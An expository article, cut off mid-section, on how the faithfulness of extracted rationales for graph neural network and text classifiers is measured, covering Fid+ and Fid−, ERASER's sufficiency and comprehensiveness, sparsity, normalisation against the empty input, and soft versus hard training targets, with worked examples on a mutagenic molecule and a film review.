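# Faithfulness of extracted rationales: fidelity, sufficiency and compactness tests for explanation subgraphs and text spans

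## What is an extracted rationale, and when is it faithful?

An extracted rationale is a part of a model's input that a person or program offers as the reason for the model's prediction. It may be a few atoms and bonds when a neural network classifies a molecule as mutagenic (liable to cause genetic mutations), or a few words when a network classifies a film review as negative. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) defines the text version as the tokens (words or pieces of words) that most influenced the model towards the label it predicted.

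Under that definition, calling something a rationale is a claim about the model, and it can be false. A rationale is faithful to the degree that it accurately represents what the prediction depended on. The networks in question have too many interacting parts for anyone to see this by inspecting them, so researchers test rationales indirectly, mostly by keeping or removing the selected part and checking how the prediction changes.

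### Two examples

The molecule comes from a set of 4,337 compounds, each labelled for its mutagenic effect on the bacterium *S. typhimurium*. In *GNNExplainer*, Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) call this dataset MUTAG, though later papers mostly call it Mutagenicity. They trained a model on it and used their method, an early explainer for graph neural networks, to find which part of a molecule lay behind the model's prediction. The method picked out a carbon ring and two chemical groups, NO2 and NH2. The running example here is a molecule that the model classes as mutagenic, with the NO2 group alone as the proposed rationale. The average molecule in the set has about 30 atoms and 31 bonds (*NICE*, 2026), so the three atoms of an NO2 group make up about a tenth of it. The rest of the molecule is the complement.

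*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a text benchmark that includes film reviews averaging 774 tokens, in which human annotators marked the passages that support the label. An invented one-sentence review is enough for most purposes here: "The photography is lovely and the cast works hard, but the plot is a tedious mess." The model classifies it as negative, and the proposed rationale is "tedious mess".

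### From input to probabilities

A classifier ends by giving each class a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the results are positive and sum to one. The review model might return 0.9 for negative and 0.1 for positive. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability. That probability also measures the model's confidence, which can change even when the predicted class stays the same. For example, deleting a word might lower the probability of "negative" from 0.9 to 0.55, and the model would still predict "negative".

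For the molecule, the classifier is a graph neural network (GNN). Each atom is a node, each bond is an edge, and each node starts with a list of numbers, called features, that encode properties such as the atom's element. As Ying and colleagues describe it, each layer of the network first computes a message along each edge from the current numbers of its two nodes. It then pools the messages that arrive at each node, for example by summing them, and combines the result with the node's old numbers to make new ones. After one layer, the nitrogen atom's numbers reflect its immediate neighbours, and after three layers they reflect atoms up to three bonds away. A last step, the readout, pools the numbers from all the nodes into one list for the whole molecule, from which the network computes its class scores.

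This mixing complicates rationales because, after a few layers, the numbers at the NO2 group already contain information about the ring it is attached to. Selecting those three nodes late in the computation is therefore different from cutting the group out of the molecule and running the network on it alone. Text models mix information between words in a similar way, and DeYoung and colleagues suspect that this is why attention weights, which a network gives to its tokens when it pools them, so often fail as explanations.

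To select a part of the input, an explainer uses a mask, which assigns a number to each edge, node or word. In a hard mask every number is 0 or 1, so each element is either included or excluded. A soft mask also allows values in between, so a bond with weight 0.4 might pass its message at 40% strength. Soft masks are easier to search for. A molecule with 31 bonds has about two billion subsets of bonds, too many to try for every prediction, but an optimiser can adjust 31 continuous numbers gradually. Ying and colleagues do this and then drop the edges with low weights. A good result with the soft mask may not hold for the resulting hard mask, which can't partially include a bond.

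Someone also has to choose how much to keep. Chan and colleagues keep the top-scoring k per cent of tokens. DeYoung and colleagues keep as many tokens as human annotators marked on average in the same dataset, but that average might have little to do with how many words the model used.

Comparing the prediction before and after such a cut requires a measure of distance between two sets of probabilities. Write *p* for the probabilities from the full input, *q* for those from the rationale alone, and *c* for a class. The cross-entropy is

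$$H(p,q) = -\sum_c p(c)\,\log q(c)$$

and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p(c)\,\log\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}.$$

Suppose the model predicts 0.9 and 0.1 from the full review (*p*), and 0.6 and 0.4 from "tedious mess" alone (*q*). With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy is 0.551 and the KL divergence is 0.226. The difference, 0.325, is the entropy of *p*, which measures the uncertainty in the original prediction. This entropy is constant for a fixed model and full input, so an explainer that lowers one measure lowers the other by the same amount. The KL divergence, unlike the cross-entropy, is always zero when the two predictions agree. This makes it easier to read as a distance, although it generally changes if *p* and *q* are swapped. Ying and colleagues optimise a simpler case in which *p* assigns probability 1 to the predicted class. The cross-entropy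 is then minus the logarithm of that class's new probability, or 0.511 here.

### Explaining a finished model, or building one that explains itself

GNNExplainer is a post-hoc explainer, which means it searches for a rationale after the model is trained and leaves the model unchanged. It therefore cannot reduce the model's accuracy, but nothing in the model's design guarantees that a small rationale for its predictions exists.

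A self-explaining model has an extractor that selects a rationale and a predictor that receives only that rationale. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) describes the graph version, and researchers have built text versions since at least 2016. For the review, the extractor would pass on "tedious mess", and the predictor would not receive the words about the photography or the cast. Chan and colleagues report that such models typically do worse at the task than ordinary ones, partly because the predictor lacks the full input.

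For models with hard selection, DeYoung and colleagues accept that if the predictor saw only the extracted words, those words are the reason for its prediction, and they report no faithfulness scores for these models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that still has to be verified, with the same tests used for post-hoc methods. They point to attention, which many researchers took to be interpretable by design until others checked. Their position seems safer, because hard selection guarantees which words the predictor received but doesn't show how the extractor chose them.

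### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg's main complaint is that researchers confuse plausibility with faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, measured in practice by how closely it matches what human annotators marked. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation can have either property without the other, and they think a plausible but unfaithful explanation is the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing reason that played no part in the prediction.

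Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not rely on human approval. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with human-marked rationales fails too. These rationales show what the model should have used, which is a poor guide to what it did use when it made a mistake, and an explanation has to cover mistakes as well. Measuring whether users make better decisions when given the explanation does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve even though the highlights describe nothing in the model.

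The film reviews in ERASER show a milder version of the split. DeYoung and colleagues took one trained classifier and ranked its tokens by several methods, including attention weights and LIME, which perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the responses. Attention agreed with the human marks better than LIME did (0.417 versus 0.280, with 0.259 for a random ranking). Deleting the top-ranked tokens, a test with problems of its own, gave the opposite order. The model's probability for its predicted class fell by an average of 0.187 for LIME and 0.129 for attention.

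The NO2 group is a harder case because its plausibility rests on real chemistry. Bacterial enzymes can convert the nitro group into a compound that causes mutations, and chemists treat nitro groups on aromatic rings as a warning sign. Yet nitrobenzene, the simplest molecule of that kind, is not mutagenic, and in *Bacterial mutagenicity test data*, a collection by a Japanese pharmaceutical industry task force, five of nine nitrobenzenes were not mutagenic either. *A systematic investigation of molecular encoding methods for drug property predictions* (2026) adds that the surrounding ring affects whether such a group becomes active. If a GNN has learned to look for a nitro group together with a certain kind of ring, its faithful rationale would include the ring. A benchmark that counts only NO2 and NH2 as correct, as *NICE* does for this dataset, would give that rationale a lower score.

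*Zorro* (2021), which proposes another explainer for GNNs, says that collecting the true rationales of a trained model is impossible. A common workaround is to build an artificial dataset in which a planted pattern determines the label, then check whether the explainer finds that pattern. However, *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, notes that the model may have reached its decisions without using the planted pattern.

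### A matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. An explanation approximates what the model does, so it loses information and must differ from the model on some inputs. A critic who looks for a counterexample will therefore find one for any method. They expect critics to keep reaching the same verdict this way without helping anyone choose an explanation, and they call for a graded standard for judging when a method is faithful enough to use. The grade might vary by model, task or region of the input, so a method could be good enough for film reviews and poor for question answering.

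The argument for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree is persuasive for extracted rationales. "Tedious mess" identifies two words but doesn't show how the model combined them or what it did with "but". No selection of words could represent the whole computation, so the most we can ask is that it identify the parts on which the prediction depended. The paper leaves the scale for measuring faithfulness as an open problem for the field, and a rationale can only be called "faithful enough" for a specified purpose.

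### Three conditions

Researchers usually want a rationale to be sufficient, necessary and compact. It is sufficient if changing or removing the rest of the input leaves the prediction the same. It is necessary (text researchers say "comprehensive") if changing or removing the rationale changes the prediction. It is compact if it is small compared with the input. "Tedious mess" might well meet all three criteria, since the two words alone sound negative and the rest of the review is all praise.

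Each condition is far too weak by itself. The whole review is sufficient, since keeping everything changes nothing, and *BAGEL* gives this as the reason size has to count. A single word such as "the" is as compact as a rationale can be but explains nothing. Necessity is also easy to satisfy if the test deletes the whole selection at once. "Tedious mess" plus "photography" passes, and so does the entire review, because with no text left the model has no basis for a confident "negative". A selection can also be necessary and small without being sufficient. Breaking one nitrogen–oxygen bond might be enough to change the molecule's prediction, but that bond alone would hardly produce the original prediction.

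The conditions can also conflict. If the review had a second sentence, "The ending is dreadful," then "tedious mess" and "dreadful" may each be sufficient, but neither would be necessary, because the other would remain when one was removed. A rationale that meets both conditions has to contain both phrases, which makes it less compact. Azzolin and colleagues describe the opposite tradeoff under stricter definitions, where a rationale is strictly sufficient if no change to the complement affects the output, and strictly necessary if every change to the rationale does. Under these definitions, a larger rationale tends to gain sufficiency and lose necessity, because it includes more parts that the model ignores. Few real rationales could pass either strict test, so actual scores are based on only some of the possible changes.

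### Where a wrong rationale does damage

A developer debugging a model needs to know why it went wrong. Suppose the review classifier has learned to treat a certain director's name as a sign of a bad film, and it labels a positive review negative. A faithful rationale contains the name, so the developer knows what to fix. An unfaithful one might show "tedious" from the phrase "never tedious", leading the developer to spend a week collecting examples of negation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) lists this kind of misdirected correction as one of the standard harms of unfaithful explanations.

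Scientists hope to use models to find patterns that people have missed. *Chemistry-intuitive explanation of graph neural networks for molecular property prediction* describes an explainer that masks whole chemical groups and records the change in the prediction. For one compound, the nitro, amino and quinone groups raised the model's prediction of toxicity and a carboxyl group lowered it, which agrees with the published chemistry. But a chemist looking for an unknown toxic group would have no published list to check against and would depend entirely on the rationale being faithful. Even a faithful rationale would show only what the model used, and a laboratory test would be needed to establish what causes the mutations.

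US law requires lenders to explain loan refusals faithfully. A lender must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of Regulation B, which governs these notices, requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau restated this duty for complex algorithms in *Circular 2022-03* (2022). The bureau withdrew the circular in 2025, but according to Shanklin and colleagues the duty still stands, and a rule change in 2026 left it in place.

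Researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed a way to produce such notices automatically. Their procedure groups related inputs into factors such as credit history, calculates how much each factor contributes to the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile, and names the factors that contribute most. Regulation B prescribes no single method for picking the reasons. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a list of selected factors can mean either that the decision depended on them or that they were enough to produce it, so a notice could be accurate in one sense and wrong in the other.

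## How are sufficiency, necessity and size scored?

Most faithfulness scores come from running the model three times, on the full input, on the rationale alone, and on the rest of the input (the complement). For example, a GNN might class a molecule with 20 bonds as mutagenic with probability 0.90. The proposed rationale consists of the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds of an NO2 group, the bond joining the group to a carbon ring, and one bond of the ring. The model gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.80 from these four bonds alone and 0.30 from the other sixteen.

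### Fid+ and Fid−

Call the full graph *G*, the rationale *S* and the complement *G∖S*. Let *f* be the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted from the full graph. Then

$$\mathrm{Fid}^{+} = f(G) - f(G\setminus S), \qquad \mathrm{Fid}^{-} = f(G) - f(S).$$

Fid+ is the drop in predicted probability when the rationale is removed, here 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Fid− is the drop when only the rationale is kept, here 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. A good rationale has a high Fid+, which shows it is necessary, and a low Fid−, which shows it is sufficient. Researchers average both scores over a test set.

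*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey of explainers, gives these probability forms alongside accuracy forms, which register only whether the predicted class changes. With ŷ for the predicted class,

$$\mathrm{Fid}^{+}_{\mathrm{acc}} = \mathbb{1}[\hat y(G\setminus S)\neq \hat y(G)], \qquad \mathrm{Fid}^{-}_{\mathrm{acc}} = \mathbb{1}[\hat y(S)\neq \hat y(G)],$$

where the symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The complement's 0.30 falls below one half, so the class flips and Fid+ is 1. The rationale's 0.80 keeps the class, so Fid− is 0. These are the best possible scores, and they hide the fact that the rationale lost a tenth of the probability. They would also be the same if the complement had returned 0.49 or 0.01, whereas a complement at 0.51 would have turned Fid+ from 1 to 0.

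In the accuracy form, an average Fid+ of 0.6 means that 60 per cent of predictions changed class. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) lists this percentage as the "probability of necessity". Its "probability of sufficiency" is the share of graphs whose rationale gives the original class, which equals one minus Fid−.

### The model's answer or the true one

Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, a framework for evaluating GNN explainers, separate two purposes. Some users want to know why the model gave its answer. Others want to know what in the data accounts for the true label, which the framework calls explaining the phenomenon. For the first purpose, Amara and colleagues use the accuracy forms above. For the second, they compare each prediction with the true label *y* and count changes in correctness:

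$$\mathrm{Fid}^{+}_{\mathrm{phen}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\mathbb{1}[\hat y(G_i)=y_i]-\mathbb{1}[\hat y(G_i\setminus S_i)=y_i]\right|.$$

Fid− has the rationale in place of the complement. PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity*, a scoring function in a software library for GNNs, implements both versions.

The two versions give a rationale different scores only when the model's original prediction is wrong and there are three or more classes. If the prediction is right, the predicted class is the true class, so both versions measure the same change. If there are only two classes, the versions agree even when the model is wrong, because any change of class makes a wrong answer right. Suppose a compound is truly a "weak" mutagen, the model calls it "strong", and deleting the rationale changes the answer to "none". The model version scores 1 because the prediction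 changed, while the phenomenon version scores 0 because the answer was wrong both times.

A test of faithfulness must use the model version, because the rationale in that example did affect the prediction. The two versions can be hard to tell apart in published formulas. *GInX-Eval* (2023), another evaluation framework, measures fidelity against the true label, while the 2020 survey prints nearly the same expression but describes *y* as the original prediction.

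### Combining the two scores

The simplest combination is the difference,

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\Delta} = \mathrm{Fid}^{+} - \mathrm{Fid}^{-},$$

which *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) reports beside the other two while proposing more robust variants of all three. In the example it is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. But in the probability form, the full-input prediction cancels out, leaving *f(S) − f(G∖S)*, or 0.80 − 0.30. Fid_Δ would still be 0.50 if the model had given the whole molecule 0.99 or 0.55. It compares the rationale with the complement and cannot show whether the rationale reproduces the original prediction.

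Amara and colleagues propose the characterization score instead, a weighted harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−:

$$C = \frac{w_{+}+w_{-}}{\dfrac{w_{+}}{\mathrm{Fid}^{+}}+\dfrac{w_{-}}{1-\mathrm{Fid}^{-}}}.$$

*A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses equal weights, which gives 2 × 0.60 × 0.90 / (0.60 + 0.90) = 0.72 for the example. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so a rationale with a perfect Fid− of 0 but an Fid+ of only 0.05 would get about 0.10, while an ordinary average would give 0.53.

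The characterization score can be too harsh when the evidence is duplicated, as in a review with two damning phrases. If a molecule has two NO2 groups and the model needs only one, an explainer that selects one group scores near zero, even though it has found something the model uses.

Amara and colleagues used the score to compare explainers on node classification, where the model labels individual nodes in a graph. No method was best on every criterion. Personalised PageRank did best on the synthetic benchmarks. It ranks nodes by how often a random walk from the target node visits them, without using the model. Such a method could do well wherever the planted pattern lies close to the target, so success on those benchmarks is weak evidence that an explainer has found what the model uses.

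### Distances between whole predictions, and the question of sign

Fid− looks at one class. An alternative is to compare all the class probabilities with the KL divergence. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give this version, called unfaithfulness:

$$U = 1-\exp\!\big(-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\big),$$

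where *p* is the prediction from the full input and *q* the prediction from the rationale. It is 0 when the two agree and approaches 1 as they diverge. In the example *p* is (0.90, 0.10) and *q* is (0.80, 0.20), so the divergence is 0.037 and *U* is 0.036. The extra information matters when there are more classes. If the full input gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the rationale gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, Fid− is 0 but *U* is 0.20.

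The KL divergence is also never negative, whereas Fid− can be. Suppose a different rationale for the same molecule raises the probability of "mutagenic" to 0.98. Its Fid− is −0.08, which beats a perfect score of 0 if lower is better. Its absolute value, 0.08, is still slightly better than the first rationale's 0.10. But *U* ranks the first rationale higher, at 0.036 against 0.081, because the KL divergence responds to ratios and the second rationale reduces the probability of "not mutagenic" by a factor of five.

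Negative values are common. The 2020 survey reports signed averages, and SubgraphX, an explainer that selects whole subgraphs, has a negative average Fid− on five of the six datasets. Values can be negative when the complement contains evidence for another class, as when a negative review also praises the photography. Signed averages can mislead because a rise of 0.3 on one input and a fall of 0.3 on another average to zero. *GInX-Eval* prevents this cancellation by taking the absolute difference for each input before averaging.

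For sufficiency, the absolute version seems better, since sufficiency means that the prediction stays the same and an overshoot is a change. For necessity, the absolute version can give a positive score to a rationale that lowered the predicted probability. If deleting the rationale raised the probability from 0.90 to 0.99, the absolute Fid+ would be 0.09, while the signed value would be −0.09. DeYoung and colleagues keep the sign and call a negative necessity score counter-intuitive, since the rationale was supposed to be the reason for the prediction.

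### Papers that swap the names

Some papers use the names Fid+ and Fid− for different quantities. In their appendix, Zhang and colleagues describe Fid+ as the change after removing the important parts, but their formula for it uses the model's output on the important subgraph. Their formula for Fid− uses the output on what remains after removal, so the two labels are exchanged from their usual meanings. The same appendix gives the characterization score in its standard form. Putting the exchanged values from the example into it (0.10 for Fid+ and 0.60 for Fid−) would yield 0.16 instead of the correct 0.72. The paper's main results use a different score, so the error need not affect them.

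*Structural Interpretations of Protein Language Model Representations via Differentiable Graph Partitioning* (Dutta, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a third convention. Its Fid+ is the share of predictions that stay the same when only the top-ranked edges are kept, and its Fid− is the share that change when those edges are removed, so higher values are better for both. The accuracy forms for the example molecule are as follows.

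| Convention | "Fid+" | "Fid−" |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1 | 0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0 | 1 |
| Dutta and colleagues | 1 | 1 |

In the protein paper, Dutta and colleagues report an Fid− close to zero, which could easily be misread as almost perfect sufficiency, its meaning under the usual naming. They mean that removing the selected edges hardly ever changes the prediction, and they list this as a limitation. They attribute it to redundancy in the model, where many different subsets of edges can support the same answer. To interpret any fidelity table, a reader has to check the formula for which part of the input the model received and whether the score counts changes or agreements.

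### The same scores for text

DeYoung and colleagues define two scores in ERASER that match the probability forms of Fid+ and Fid−. Comprehensiveness, the equivalent of Fid+, is the probability lost when the rationale's tokens are removed. Sufficiency, the equivalent of Fid−, is the probability lost when only those tokens remain, so a low score means the rationale is sufficient. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, by Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), reverses the sufficiency scale by subtracting the loss from one. The example would therefore have a sufficiency of 0.10 in ERASER and 0.90 in Carton, Rathore and Tan's paper. The names are as inconsistent here as in graph research. *BAGEL* applies both measures to graphs and keeps the names used for text.

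Many explainers output a ranking of tokens, and the score then depends on where someone cuts it. DeYoung and colleagues reduce this dependence by cutting at the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent and averaging:

$$\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\Big(f(x)-f(x\setminus r_k)\Big),$$

where *x* is the text, *r_k* is the set of tokens up to the *k*th cut, and *|B|* is the number of cuts, here five. The term for *k* = 0 is zero if nothing has gone yet. They call the result the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), and they define it for sufficiency in the same way.

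The average measures the ranking as a whole and is less informative about the particular rationale a user sees. Suppose one ranking loses 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 at the five cuts and another loses 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Both average 0.36, but a user who sees only the top 1 per cent gets a much better rationale from the second. The number of tokens in each cut also depends on the length of the text. The top 1 per cent is about eight tokens in a film review of 774 tokens, but less than one token in e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs averaging 16 tokens.

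Neither average has an obvious threshold for a good score, so DeYoung and colleagues also score random rankings as a baseline. On the film reviews, a random ranking gets 0.058 for comprehensiveness, well below both LIME and attention, and 0.330 for sufficiency, against 0.093 for LIME. On e-SNLI, attention has a sufficiency of 0.583, which is worse than the random ranking's 0.487, meaning that randomly chosen words preserved the prediction better than the words with the most attention.

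### Saturation and the empty input

Because of the softmax function, equal losses of evidence can produce different Fid+ scores. With two classes, the probability depends only on the margin between the class scores. If a deletion halves the margin from 2 to 1, the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73, which gives an Fid+ of 0.15. If a deletion halves the margin from 10 to 5, the probability falls from 0.99995 to 0.993, which gives an Fid+ of only 0.007, even though the margin shrank by five times as much. The probability in the second case is saturated, meaning it is so close to 1 that large changes in the margin barely affect it. A low Fid+ on a very confident model may therefore reflect the model's confidence more than any fault in the rationale.

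The opposite problem appears when a model favours one class even with no input. Carton and colleagues give the example of a model that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments and classifies an empty comment as "no attack". The human rationale for the harmless comment "makes sense . have a good one ." contained no words but scored 0.971 for sufficiency. Its comprehensiveness score was 0.

Their remedy is to measure each score against the empty input. They call the fall in probability from the full input to the empty one the null difference. Writing ∅ for the empty input, and setting aside the clipping that keeps scores between 0 and 1, the normalised scores are

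$$\mathrm{NormSuff}=\frac{f(S)-f(\varnothing)}{f(G)-f(\varnothing)}, \qquad \mathrm{NormComp}=\frac{f(G)-f(G\setminus S)}{f(G)-f(\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the empty graph gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.30. The rationale then recovers 0.50 of the 0.60 that the full molecule adds, so its normalised sufficiency is 0.83. Its normalised comprehensiveness is 1, because deleting it lowers the probability to or below that of the empty graph. If the empty graph instead gives 0.75, the rationale's 0.80 is only 0.05 higher, and its normalised sufficiency falls to 0.33, although Fid− is 0.10 in both cases.

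Normalisation changed several of the results in the paper. Rationales for "no attack" were barely more informative than an empty rationale. In FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, a gap in comprehensiveness between the two classes mostly disappeared, which suggests that the model's bias caused it. Similar gaps remained in film reviews and in MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset.

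The score is undefined if the model is as confident on the empty input as on the full one, because the denominator is zero. If the two confidences are nearly equal, small differences in confidence produce large differences in the score. The method also assumes that the model's response to an empty input is meaningful, which is doubtful if the model never saw one in training. It corrects for the model's confidence on the empty input, but not for saturation at the top of the scale.

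### Human rationales do not always score well

Carton and colleagues developed these corrections while checking the assumption that human-marked rationales score well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Researchers used the rationales as a gold standard and the two scores as measures of quality, but as far as Carton and colleagues knew, nobody had systematically tested one against the other. They did so on six text datasets with four kinds of model, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a large pretrained language model.

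Human rationales often scored poorly. With RoBERTa, the most accurate model overall, their comprehensiveness ranged only from about 0.3 to 0.5. In five of the six datasets, they were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests, two much simpler methods. The same rationale can therefore score worse with a better model. Scores also kept changing during training after accuracy had settled, so two equally accurate versions of one model could score the same rationale differently. Carton and colleagues conclude that comparing these scores across models requires care.

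Human rationales can score low for different reasons. One annotator, marking evidence for the year an album came out, left out the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005. Another marked only one of two insults in a comment. The marked insult was fully sufficient, but comprehensiveness was 0.001 because the other insult remained. In a third case, the annotator marked "sits" and "laying" as the contradiction between two sentences about a man on a couch. Sufficiency was 0.002, which Carton and colleagues attribute to the model not having learned the expected rule.

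The last case counts against the model, and the low score is arguably correct. The finding fits the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. It is no reason to discard the scores, but it means that an explainer trained to imitate human rationales may do badly on them.

The size of a probability change is also a poor guide to whether the model's answers remain correct. On MultiRC, the human rationales had a sufficiency of 0.85 on the reversed scale, so the model lost some confidence in its original answers when it read only the rationales, but its accuracy rose. On e-SNLI, sufficiency was 0.77 and accuracy clearly fell.

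### Size

The usual measure of compactness is sparsity, the share of the input that the rationale leaves out:

$$\mathrm{Sparsity} = 1-\frac{|S|}{|G|}.$$

Here |S| and |G| count edges, nodes or features. Keeping 4 of 20 bonds gives a sparsity of 0.80, and a higher value means a smaller rationale. The 2020 survey describes sparsity as the fraction selected, but its formula, like the one above, gives the fraction left out.

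Fid+ and Fid− need to be reported with a measure of explanation size because neither reliably penalises an explanation for including unnecessary parts of the input. An explanation consisting of the complete input has an Fid− of 0 and, as *Zorro* points out, the maximum Fid+, so it can also get a high characterization score.

The survey therefore recommends comparing explainers at equal sparsity. In its comparison on Graph-SST2, which turns film-review sentences into graphs with words as nodes, each explainer kept 30 per cent of the graph, or about three words out of an average of ten. Fid+ was 0.315 for SubgraphX, 0.095 for GNNExplainer and 0.092 for a random selection, so at this size, deleting GNNExplainer's selection affected the model's prediction hardly more than deleting random words. GNNExplainer's Fid− was better than random, at 0.199 against 0.275, so its selection still carried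 some information.

Equal budgets make comparisons between explainers fair but may suit individual inputs badly. A 20 per cent budget fits the four-bond rationale in a molecule of 20 bonds, but in a molecule of 60 bonds containing the same group, it forces the explainer to add eight more bonds. Amara and colleagues prefer a fixed maximum number of edges because people can only take in so many, though they say that no single size is good for every explanation. A limit of four would fit both molecules but be too small for one with two NO2 groups, where the selection has to cover both groups to be necessary. A third option is to keep every edge whose mask weight exceeds a threshold, which *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) sets at 0.5. The size can then vary with the input, but it also depends on how each explainer scales its weights.

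Human annotations suggest that the right rationale size can vary widely within one dataset. Carton and colleagues found that annotators marked about 35 per cent of the words in comments with personal attacks and under 5 per cent in comments without them. In e-SNLI, the share was close to 40 per cent when the first sentence implied the second and 16 per cent when it neither implied nor contradicted it. A single size budget for either dataset would be too large for one class or too small for another.

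Carton and colleagues also tested how much of a rationale is unnecessary by deleting random tokens from it at increasing rates and tracking both normalised scores. Sufficiency falls quickly if most of the rationale is needed, and slowly if the deleted tokens are irrelevant or redundant. Comprehensiveness can be used to distinguish these last two cases. It falls quickly when the tokens are redundant evidence, because they move into the complement and can support the prediction from there, but changes little when they are irrelevant. By this test, the human rationales for film reviews contained a lot of repeated evidence, as one would expect when a critic criticises a film over several paragraphs.

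## How is a rationale trained to reproduce the full-input prediction?

Many explainers choose a rationale by adjusting a mask until the prediction from the selected part of the input is close to the prediction from the full input. They usually measure closeness with cross-entropy. Sufficiency scores are based on the same comparison, but they are used to evaluate a rationale after it has been chosen.

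### Why a lower cross-entropy means a closer match

Call the prediction from the full input *p*, and let *q* be the prediction that the same trained model gives when it reads the input through the mask. For every class *c*,

$$\log q(c) = \log p(c) - \log\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}.$$

Multiplying both sides by −*p(c)* and adding up the classes gives

$$\underbrace{-\sum_c p(c)\log q(c)}_{H(p,q)} \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)}_{H(p)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_c p(c)\log\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

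Changing the mask does not change *H(p)*, so the mask with the lowest cross-entropy also has the lowest KL divergence. The divergence is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so *H(p)* is the lowest loss any mask can reach. A loss of 0.33 is an almost perfect match for a prediction of 0.9 and 0.1, where the minimum is 0.325, but a poor match for a prediction of 0.99 and 0.01, where the minimum is 0.056. Raw training losses are therefore hard to compare between inputs without first subtracting the entropy.

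### Soft and hard targets

An explainer can match either the whole distribution *p* (a soft target) or only the predicted label (a hard target). This choice can change which rationale scores best.

The model classes the 20-bond molecule from earlier as mutagenic with probability 0.9. Candidate A, the four-bond rationale around the NO2 group, gives a probability of 0.8. Candidate B, a different set of bonds, gives 0.99.

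| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the rationale | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.99, 0.01 |
| Cross-entropy with the full distribution | 0.362 | 0.470 |
| KL divergence | 0.037 | 0.144 |
| Cross-entropy with the predicted label | 0.223 | 0.010 |
| Absolute difference in probability | 0.10 | 0.09 |

A has the lower loss under the soft target, and B under the hard one. The absolute difference also favours B, though only just.

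The slopes of the two losses show why. With two classes, the model's probability depends on the margin between the class scores. If *q* now stands for the probability of "mutagenic", the slope of the soft loss with respect to that margin is *q* − 0.9, so training raises a rationale's probability when it is below 0.9 and lowers it when it is above. The slope of the hard loss is *q* − 1, which is always negative, so training keeps raising the probability even after it exceeds the model's own confidence.

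*Learning to Explain*, a method described below, also uses a soft target. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) rewrites that method's objective as training on labels drawn at random from the model's own probabilities, which is the same, on average, as matching the full distribution. Nine labels in ten would be "mutagenic" and one would be "not mutagenic". B has a slightly lower loss than A on the nine, but on the tenth its loss is 4.6, against 1.6 for A.

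*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) proves that, with a hard target, the loss is lowest when the rationale keeps every edge with a positive contribution and drops all the others. The proof treats the model's score as a sum of positive and negative contributions from neighbouring nodes. Real networks are not this simple, but the result fits candidate B, which keeps all of the evidence for "mutagenic" and drops the evidence against it. The full molecule has a margin of 2.2 and B has a margin of 4.6, so under this additive assumption the bonds that B leaves out contribute −2.4.

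In the film review, a hard target would similarly favour dropping the praise for the photography and the cast. That may be reasonable if the aim is to find which words supported the label. But the soft target is closer to sufficiency, because a rationale also fails sufficiency if its prediction overshoots the full-input prediction. If the model already gives the label a probability of 0.999, the two targets are almost identical, so the choice hardly matters.

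### From mutual information to a practical loss

GNNExplainer starts from a different quantity. Ying and colleagues define the best rationale as the subgraph *S* with the highest mutual information with the prediction *Y*, which they write as

$$\mathrm{MI}(Y,S) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid G=S).$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. *H(Y)* is constant because the model stays fixed, so maximising the mutual information means minimising the second term, the model's uncertainty when given only *S*.

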